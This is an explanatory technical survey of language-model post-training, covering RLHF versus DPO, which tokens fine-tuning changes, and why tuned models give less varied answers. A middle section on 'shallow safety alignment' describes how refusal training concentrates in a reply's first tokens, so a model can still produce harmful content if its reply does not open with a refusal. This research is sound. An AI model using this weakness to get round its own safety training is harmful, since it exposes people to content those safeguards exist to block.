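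Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out when the two methods should reach equally good results. They assume that a single score lies behind the raters' choices, and measure success by that score minus the KL penalty. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, the outcome depends on what the two models are able to represent:

| | Reward model can represent the score | Reward model cannot |
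|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter model fitted this pattern. RLHF did better when the researchers froze half of the language model's layers, and DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead.

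With limited data, DPO has a harder learning problem than reward modeling. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a DPO model has to encode the same information in its token probabilities, and the right probability for a token depends on all the ways the reference model might finish the answer. For a simplified two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model's error can shrink like $k \ln d / n$ with $n$ comparisons, while DPO's shrinks only like $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, that is $345/n$ against $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. The proof assumes an estimator designed to find a few important features, which developers don't normally use to train reward models. Still, in tests with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, ordinary reward models also learned more than DPO from small datasets.

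Developers can also run DPO online, where they repeatedly sample pairs of answers from the current model and have raters or an AI judge label them. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can beat both standard DPO and RLHF in some cases where neither the language model nor the reward model is flexible enough, but that it cannot compensate when only the language model is limited. Ren and Sutherland expect the squeezing effect to be weaker when the answers come from the model itself, because those answers are already fairly likely.

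The refusal experiment complicates this advice. Its comparisons paired the models' own answers, sampled once before training, and displacement was severe. Displacement did not occur when Razin and colleagues used human-labeled answers from a varied set of other models. Using a model's own answers probably reduces one cause of displacement but aggravates the other, because two samples from the same model tend to be alike. Fresh samples therefore do not remove the need to check that the two answers really differ.

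### What the variants change

The most direct remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term, $-\lambda \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the loss. This term grows as the chosen answer becomes less likely. In the refusal experiment, adding it prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. The term also rewards copying the chosen answer's exact wording, whether or not that answer is especially good.

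In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. In ordinary DPO, the loss stays the same if both log-ratios fall by the same amount. With the factor, such a fall increases the loss because the chosen answer's log-ratio has more weight. The drawback is a smaller margin. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a single training step, the factor's effects on the chosen answer's log-probability and on the margin are both proportional to $1-f$. In measurements on UltraFeedback with Llama 3-8B, the effect on the log-probability was positive for 71.4% of comparisons, and the effect on the margin was negative for 81.7%. They recommend keeping $f$ close to 1 and report better results than DPO on a conversation benchmark.

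Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, penalize changes in the pair's combined probability:

$$\lambda \left(\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2.$$

The version used in training replaces each probability with a per-token average. In the railway example, the penalty is zero if B gains exactly what C loses, and 0.42λ if the pair's total falls from 0.20 to 0.105. But the penalty also discourages moving probability from D to B, which is where most of the possible improvement lies, so it suits a model that already answers questions.

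Im and colleagues also help explain how DPO can improve answers while making the chosen ones less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-ratios of most tokens stayed between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in an answer was typically around −10. A single token that low makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write nearly all the rest. The penalty mainly reduced these extreme drops.

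Ren and Sutherland's remedy keeps the DPO loss unchanged but first fine-tunes the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected answers are no longer very unlikely when DPO pushes their probability down. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained with the usual procedure, winning 47% of comparisons against it. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six, it won 67% and 54%, so part of the benefit may be temporary.

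The most common variant in recent training recipes divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, mainly so that long answers don't dominate. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* uses it with β = 5.0 for OLMo 2, an open model. For a 250-token answer, this is equivalent to a weight of 0.02 on the ordinary log-ratio, which is less strict than an ordinary β of 0.1. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalization to its own variant significantly lowered scores on two of its benchmarks, and suggests that normalization favors a high average reward per token over a high total reward. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combines length normalization with the supervised fine-tuning term, because without normalization a model could have learned some of the paper's style comparisons from length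 alone.

In 2026, developers still use DPO, often as one stage among several. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, describes one pass of length-normalized DPO on fixed comparisons, followed by alternating supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a dataset from the Olmo 3 project that pairs reasoning by a 32-billion-parameter model with much weaker reasoning by a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The model is meant to learn from the gap in quality, even if the better answer is no longer worth imitating. Such unequal pairs also seem less likely to cause displacement than pairs of similar refusals.

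The first attempt at DPO made Instella-MoE less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning, although the same recipe had not caused this problem in a conventional model. Instella-MoE sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. The developers suspected that the problem came from the mechanisms that keep those subnetworks evenly used, which they had set for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. When they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved the quality of the answers and preserved the model's reasoning.

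## Which tokens change and which do not

Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO all change next-token probabilities, so researchers can see where a tuned model differs from its base model by comparing the two token by token. The large differences usually occur at a small share of positions, but that share is a poor measure of how much the answers have changed.

### Comparing two models on the same text

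The usual method starts with an answer that the tuned model writes by greedy decoding, always picking its most likely token. At each position, the base model receives the prompt and the answer so far, and ranks the possible next tokens. Lin and colleagues call the position of the tuned model's token in this ranking its base rank. They class a position as unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) applies the same cutoff to mathematical reasoning, and divides each answer into 100 equal stretches because the answers vary so much in length.

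Ranks ignore how far the probabilities have moved. Another method compares the two models' whole distributions at each position, often with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), even when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other might write. For the earlier shift of "yes" and "no" from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.10 nats, which is about the threshold researchers have used for a substantial change.

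### Openings and matters of style

Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. The base model ranked 77.7% of the chat version's tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. In two other pairs, where the tuned model was trained only on demonstrations, fewer than 10% of tokens also fell outside the base model's top three.

Many of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to apologies and refusals. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the tokens for the breed's name, weight and length were unshifted. The two models also differed less as an answer went on. After about the fifth token, the chat version's tokens had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions, and toward the end the base model gave them probabilities close to 1.

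Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. They also tested whether a prompt could replace the training. Given fixed instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style, base models matched or beat some tuned versions on the paper's own benchmark. This is good evidence that the base models already had much of the ability. The token counts are weaker evidence because they don't measure how each changed token affects the rest of the answer.

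### A few decisive tokens in mathematical reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can change even fewer tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics, using 32 answers to each problem from the 2024 AIME competition. One version was trained with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe, and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets favored tokens gain more probability from each batch. Divergence from the base model was near zero at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL and over 83% for DAPO.

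These figures depend partly on a sampling setting. Before measuring the divergence, the software kept only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.7, and rescaled their probabilities. If there are two possible tokens and training raises the probability of one from 0.75 to 0.99, only that token is kept in both models, so the measured divergence is zero instead of 0.08. However, the changes remained sparse when Meng and colleagues tried other cutoffs and estimates of the full distributions.

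Average divergence was highest at the start of an answer and rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its result and stops. The distributions mostly stayed the same at numerals and operators, and changed more often at function words and terms related to reasoning. Whether a distribution changed depended more on the context than on the word. For example, "the" was one of the most frequent tokens at changed positions, but the distributions barely changed at the great majority of places where it occurred.

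Even where the divergence exceeded 0.1 nats, the trained model's most likely token was usually already likely under the base model. It was among the base model's top three tokens at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of these tokens for DAPO, and almost none for SimpleRL, had a base probability below 0.01. This fits the reward-tilted formula, under which an unlikely token becomes the most likely one only if it leads to much higher rewards.

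A different training signal can promote tokens that the starting model ranked lower. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO so that, in correct answers, it gives extra weight to tokens the model would have been less likely to choose if it had seen a solution. On 30 hard problems, ordinary GRPO kept about 80% of the starting model's leading candidates at changed positions, while the modified version kept about half of the top 20. The modified version also promoted tokens with a starting probability below 0.001 to first place more than ten times as often as ordinary GRPO did.

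Meng and colleagues tested whether the few changed tokens account for the better scores by having one model write an answer and replacing some of its tokens with the other model's. They measured the divergence between the two models at each position. When it exceeded a threshold, they drew the next token from the second model, and the first model then continued. The table shows the results on the 2024 AIME, excluding replacements where both models chose the same token.

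| Main writer | Source of replacements | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy without replacements | Accuracy with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing a small share of tokens added or removed nearly the whole gain. On the 2025 competition, 13 replacements per answer raised the base model from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more replacements, so the gain did not depend on a single token. Most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable to a reader, even when they led the trained model to wrong answers. The earlier token-replacement experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base is consistent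 with these results.

The software used the trained model at every position to determine which words to replace and what to replace them with, so the replacements carried information that the base model lacked. These experiments therefore don't show that the base model was a few words away from solving the problems unaided.

### Demonstrations change more tokens than reinforcement learning

Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on demonstrations. This produced many more high-divergence positions than DAPO did, and raised divergence throughout the answer instead of mainly at the start. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used base ranks and found a similar contrast between training methods in models trained on reasoning problems generated from programming contests.

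| Method | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The three starting models, two Qwen3 models and a distilled DeepSeek model, had already been fine-tuned, so the ranks measure the change from a tuned model. The paper doesn't specify which of the three the ranks describe. After supervised fine-tuning, the shifted tokens included many words from task descriptions, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". After GRPO, they were more often words used in calculation, such as "count", "sum" and "total".

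One likely reason for the contrast is that the two methods train on different text. Reinforcement learning uses answers written by the model itself, so most of their tokens were already probable. When a token has a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its logit is only 0.01 times the advantage. Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations written by another model or a person, which contain more tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and these produce much larger gradients. Zhang and colleagues also used about 114,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and about 10,000 prompts for GRPO, so the method alone may not explain the whole gap.

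GRPO nevertheless led to higher average mathematics scores than supervised fine-tuning for all three models, and higher general reasoning scores for two of them. If the token figures are typical of the three models, it shifted less than a twentieth as many tokens. A larger share of shifted tokens therefore doesn't imply a larger improvement.

### How a small share of tokens can change an answer

The railway example shows that token ranks can reveal little about how training changes the output. Suppose again that A begins with "It", B and C with "The", and D with "When", and that B and C diverge at a single later token. After training at β = 1, greedy decoding produces B, the correct and explained answer. The base model gives "The" a probability of 0.20, tied with "It" and behind "When" at 0.60, so the first token is marginal. Where B and C diverge, the base model already favors B by 0.75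 to 0.25, so every token after the first is unshifted. B therefore contains no shifted tokens, even though greedy decoding from the base model would have produced more quiz questions.

A comparison of greedy ranks also would not detect the growing risk of a wrong answer. At the point where B and C diverge, C's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.35, but C stays in second place. Sampled whole answers would contain the wrong year almost five times as often as before training.

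The comparison also makes agreement more likely by having the base model continue text written by the tuned model. After "Thank you for asking! The", an informative sentence is a natural continuation in ordinary writing too, but the base model might rarely have written that opening itself. A shifted token, meaning one outside the base model's top three, has a base probability of at most 0.25, because at least three other tokens are as likely. If 5% of the tokens in a 200-token answer are shifted, those ten tokens alone multiply the answer's base probability by at most $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million. High agreement at each position therefore doesn't make the whole answer likely, although this calculation exaggerates the difference in meaning because the base model could express the same content in other words.

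Kim and colleagues tested how much a single position in an answer can matter. They found the position where showing the model a correct solution would most change its next-token probabilities, inserted "Wait, let me reconsider" there, and let the model continue. On problems that Qwen3-8B seldom solved, this corrected about 18% of its wrong answers, roughly twice the rate for inserting the phrase at a random position or where the solution would change the probabilities least. The phrase is several tokens long and encourages the model to look for errors, but its effect also depended on where it was inserted.

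The token comparisons support the claim that tuned models take much of their factual content from pretraining, which is narrower than the superficial alignment hypothesis. They don't show that tuning has only a superficial effect, because a change in how an answer begins can determine which facts and methods the model uses in the rest of it.

### Why safety training gathers at the start

Refusals are an extreme case of early tokens deciding the rest of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that the KL divergence between safety-trained models and the same models without safety training is largely in the first few tokens of the answer. They call this "shallow safety alignment". Making simple refusal openings more likely was enough to make a model without safety training similarly safe. A model with shallow safety training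 can pass ordinary tests but still give a harmful answer if its reply does not begin with a refusal.

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) suggests three reasons why training a model to refuse mainly changes the first tokens of its replies. People usually refuse at the beginning of a reply, so refusals in the training examples also start there. The KL penalty discourages changes beyond those needed to produce a refusal. Because each token depends on the ones before it, changing the opening is an efficient way to change the rest of the reply.

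*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an explanation based on learning. Once a refusal has begun, the rest is easy to predict, so the later tokens provide little to learn from. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient shrinks as the demonstrated token becomes more probable. Demonstrations that refuse from the first word also contain no examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer.

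A shallow change in the output doesn't rule out a deeper one inside the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs that a model recognizes harmful content grow stronger as the answer continues. These signs were hard to detect at ordinary tokens but became clear when the researchers reinserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Reinserting it partway through an answer also triggered refusals more strongly than checking the prompt alone.

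Where the change occurs also depends on the training design. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it responds. In this model, divergence from the version without safety training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The decisive tokens are still few, but they no longer form a standard refusal opening.

### Where corpus frequency still affects accuracy

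Fine-tuning barely changes most next-token distributions, so a tuned model should keep some of its base model's tendency to produce common text, even where that tendency conflicts with the task. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both fine-tuned, on tasks with one correct answer. The models were more accurate when that answer was probable text.

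The probabilities of the questions and answers were too closely correlated to separate statistically, so McCoy and colleagues used a task in which the model swaps each article in a sentence, such as "the", with a neighboring word. They varied the direction of the swap and whether the original or the result was grammatical. Both models did best when the result was grammatical, although the rule was equally simple in every version. This suggests that performance depends mainly on the answer's probability rather than the question's.

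Training a model to reason did not remove the effect. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on four tasks, including decoding shift ciphers, which shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Its decoding accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On all four tasks, o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It often did better than the other models tested but had the same pattern of errors.

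The reward-tilted formula suggests why correctness rewards may leave such a gap. Suppose a model chooses between the correct decoding and a wrong but fluent sentence with a reference probability of 0.20. The correct decoding earns a reward of 1, the wrong sentence earns 0, and β is 0.5, so training multiplies the correct decoding's probability by 7.4 before rescaling. After training, the model chooses the correct decoding 88% of the time if it also started at 0.20, but only 42% of the time if it started at 0.02. A smaller β would raise both percentages and narrow the gap. Since o1 dates from 2024, the effect may be considerably smaller in current models.

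More recently, Zhang and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model programming-contest problems and asked it to work out the answer for one specific input. With the original wording, the model tried to write code in 38.7% of its attempts, and its overall accuracy was 23.8%. When they rewrote the same calculations as everyday stories, it tried to write code in only 0.7% of attempts, and accuracy rose to 42.2%. They attribute the difference to the contest format, which they say prompted the model to recall familiar programs instead of reasoning about the input.

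That explanation fits the idea that a common continuation can displace a more useful one, but it probably accounts for only part of the gap. Even when the model did not write code, it correctly answered 27.2% of the problems in their original wording. Removing the background story raised overall accuracy to 34.4%, although the model still tried to write code in 29.9% of its attempts. The rewritten problems may therefore also have been easier to understand.

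## Why fine-tuned models give less varied answers

A model should give the same answer every time if a question has only one right answer. But many requests, such as for a joke, a character's name or a plausible survey reply, have a wide range of acceptable answers. Fine-tuned models tend to repeat one or a few of them, which researchers call mode collapse. The training objective is part of the cause, because it can concentrate probability on one answer even when the rewards are accurate. The training data also contribute, because raters tend to prefer conventional text and demonstrations are often alike.

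### How strong the effect is and when it appears

Random draws are a convenient test because the correct distribution is known. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, a fine-tuned OpenAI model from 2024, to pick one option at random according to stated probabilities. They repeated each request 200 times at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own output probabilities unchanged. For each of seven target distributions, a single option made up over 94% of the replies. When asked to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model always chose A. It switched to B when they swapped the percentages, so it was using the instruction but treating the more likely option as the only one.

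Without a stated target, GPT-4o favored certain numbers. When asked for a random whole number, it picked 42 in 78% of replies for the range 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of replies for the range 1 to 10. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of replies. Newer models can behave similarly. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city.

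To see when the problem arises, Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between a model's replies and the target:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P(i) - Q(i)|.$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A model that always chooses A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has a distance of 0.3. The table shows the average over five targets for OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training.

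| Checkpoint | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

The base model already sampled inaccurately, and every later stage increased the error. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each account for about two-fifths of the increase. These shares depend on the order of the stages, so they don't measure how much error each method would add alone.

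More training does not by itself cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder, made by continuing to pretrain a Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of tokens, had a distance from the targets of 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version of the same base model had a distance of 0.540. Preference training is not necessary for the problem either. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3 had a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model, and its public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF.

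Fiction shows a similar pattern. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters write stories that begin "Once upon a time". An AI judge labeled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers measured how much the labels varied. Variety increased with model size among base models but decreased among instruction-tuned models.

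Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned their own models. The models that fit the demonstrations more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding demonstrations reduced variety further. Unlike the survey answers described earlier, these demonstrations were narrow, and larger models fit them more closely.

### What the objective does

Preference training adds another source of concentration. Under the reward-tilted distribution, the ratio of two answers' probabilities is

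$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used this ratio to ask whether a perfectly trained model would give varied answers. Suppose two stories are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, the exponent is 100, so the first story becomes more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the second. For the first story to be only twice as likely, the rewards would have to differ by less than 0.0007, a smaller difference in story quality than any reward model can measure.

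Raising β preserves more of the second story's probability, but it also keeps more probability on bad answers. Two good answers can be equally likely at only one value of β. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, an answer with a reward of 0.75 starts out 6.7 times as likely as an answer with a reward of 1.0. The two become equally likely at β = 0.132. The lower-reward answer is more likely above that value, and the higher-reward answer is more likely below it.

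Equally rewarded answers keep the ratio of probabilities they had before fine-tuning, as A and B did in the railway example. Lowering β therefore removes wrong answers but doesn't make a rare correct answer more common relative to the other correct answers. The same is true when the KL divergence in the penalty is taken in the opposite direction.

The first version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* described the optimal distributions under common settings as often "unimodal" (single-peaked). The ICLR 2026 version makes the weaker claim that a small β and equal verifiable rewards "tend to" produce targets concentrated on a single high-reward region. This is easier to defend, because two correct answers that start out equally likely and earn equal rewards remain equally likely at the optimum.

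In practice, training can reduce variety more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, giving the same reward for either number in the right format. The ratio between the two numbers should have stayed the same, but with ordinary training, all but one run ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

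Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the loss of variety to the path of training rather than its endpoint. In their simplified model, each answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, the update rule given earlier. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers have the other 0.6. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6, but their logits rise by 0.18 and 0.06 in a step of size 1. The ratio of their probabilities rises from 3 to 3.4, although they earned the same reward.

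Collapse is not inevitable when training includes a KL penalty, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that it is and that the penalty can only oppose it. In the same simplified setting, the penalized objective has a single optimum, where the ratio returns to 3. The upward push also weakens as wrong answers become rare. However, when β is 0.001, the penalty is so weak that a run may end long before the ratio recovers. Random variation between small groups of samples can also make one answer dominate.

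### What the preference data add

The training objective can only amplify differences in reward, and some of those differences may come from raters' taste for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this taste typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). They cite psychological research in which people tended to like things they had seen before and to judge text as more truthful when it was easy to process.

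Their model of the reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the usefulness of the answer, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. A base model serves as the reference model, so its log-probability measures how typical the text is. In the reward-tilted formula, the typicality term turns into another factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$ and the noise cancels, which leaves

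$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose two equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Without typicality bias, they would keep those probabilities. With a bias of α = 0.2 and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, each probability is raised to the power 1 + α/β = 3, which gives 0.77 and 0.23 after rescaling. If β is 0.01, the exponent is 21 and the more common joke has a probability of 0.9998. A slight preference for familiar text can therefore nearly eliminate an equally good alternative when the KL penalty is weak.

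To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then estimated how much an answer's log-probability per token under a base model predicted its helpfulness rating. The weight was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. Raters therefore gave higher ratings to more typical answers even when correctness was equal.

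Even among answers matched on correctness, more typical text may be clearer or better organized, in which case part of the estimated weight on typicality reflects a real advantage. This would weaken the claim that raters are biased, but if clearer text is also more typical, rewarding clarity would narrow the answers in the same way.

The estimates also don't show how strong the narrowing is. They apply to the average log-probability per token, while the exponent in the formula applies to the probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of 0.0057 on the total log-probability. If β is 0.1 and the reward model keeps the same scale, the exponent would be only 1.06. Typicality bias is a plausible contributor, but these figures don't establish it as the main cause. It also cannot explain the collapse in models trained only on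 demonstrations.

### Similar answers from different models

If developers use similar data and methods, their models may also converge on the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They then converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

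In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Some of these answers shared whole phrases, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two relevant answers to one request will share a topic, vocabulary and format. They reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models, looking at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and 20% to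 32% of them scored above 0.8.

A threshold of 0.8 therefore cannot separate repeated ideas from different ideas about the same topic. Still, some excess similarity remains. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Neither study has a usable human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

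The critique also disputes the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When a language model labeled the original answers, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. Among answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Answers on this topic are still heavily concentrated, but with one dominant metaphor and many rare ones instead of two clusters.

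Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when answers had similar overall quality but individual raters' preferences differed. This makes the objective's sensitivity to small reward gaps more worrying. Gaps between good answers may reflect quirks of the reward model more than shared judgment, and a small β would still turn them into large differences in probability.

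These studies provide little evidence about how much of the similarity comes from fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear and suggest shared data sources or training text written by other models as possible explanations. Comparisons between base models and their fine-tuned versions provide better evidence of how much fine-tuning contributes.

### Asking for several answers at once

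Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities by dividing every logit by the same larger number, but the maximum of 2 in OpenAI's interface is sometimes too low to restore much variety. The logit of GPT-4o's most likely option was sometimes more than 14 above that of the runner-up, and getting a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature of about 17.

Higher temperatures also make nonsense more likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 14 models and found that acceptable next tokens were often mixed in with unacceptable ones far down the ranking. A higher temperature raises the probability of both, while a cutoff that removes the bad tokens also removes good ones. These losses multiply over a long answer. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the acceptable continuations at each of ten positions, only about 35% of the acceptable ten-token sequences can still be generated.

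Another approach is to ask for several answers in one reply. When a model writes five different jokes in a row, the first joke is already in the context when it starts the second, and repeating it would be a poor continuation. Separate requests for one joke all start from the same context, so the model can produce the same joke each time.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers and the probability of each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The paper argues that the most likely response to such a request is a list resembling the spread of jokes in the pretraining text, rather than the single most typical joke. It reports that creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse with this method as with requests for one answer at a time. The method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, with no reported loss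 of factual accuracy or safety.

The stated probabilities may not cause the improvement. Jang and colleagues compared ten prompts on five distributions. The eight that asked for one draw at a time had average distances from the target between 0.43 and 0.52, even when they included a warning about bias or a sampling procedure. Asking for probabilities reduced the distance to 0.03, but so did asking for a list of examples. The prompts specified the correct distribution, so the test doesn't show whether probabilities help with jokes or stories, where the model has to supply the distribution itself.

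Listing also helps with open-ended requests. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added up the quality scores of the distinct answers in a set of 50 and divided by the highest possible total. The best of 18 models scored 23.8% when asked to list as many answers as possible and 18.5% when asked for one at a time. But answers given one at a time were better on average, and later answers in a list were worse than earlier ones. In Springer and colleagues' story tests, asking for several stories together increased variety, but not to the level of the base models.

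Rewording a request for a single answer has less certain benefits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts for metaphors, including one that asked the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised the measured diversity of the vectors in most comparisons. Under the most effective prompts, the most common idea accounted for about 35% of the answers that an AI judge could classify, down from 48%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

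### Changing the reward

Prompting leaves the model's probabilities for a single answer unchanged, so some researchers have tried to prevent the collapse during training. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives rarer good answers a bonus that cancels their disadvantage under the reference model. It treats every answer with a reward of at least some threshold $\tau$ as good, and picks the most likely of these, $z$, as an anchor. The reward for any good answer $y$ then becomes

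$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Substituting this into the reward-tilted formula cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so every good answer gets the same probability. For the two jokes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, rewards of 1 each and β = 0.1, the more common joke is the anchor and keeps its reward. The other joke's reward rises to $1 + 0.1 \ln 1.5 \approx 1.04$, which makes the two equally likely.

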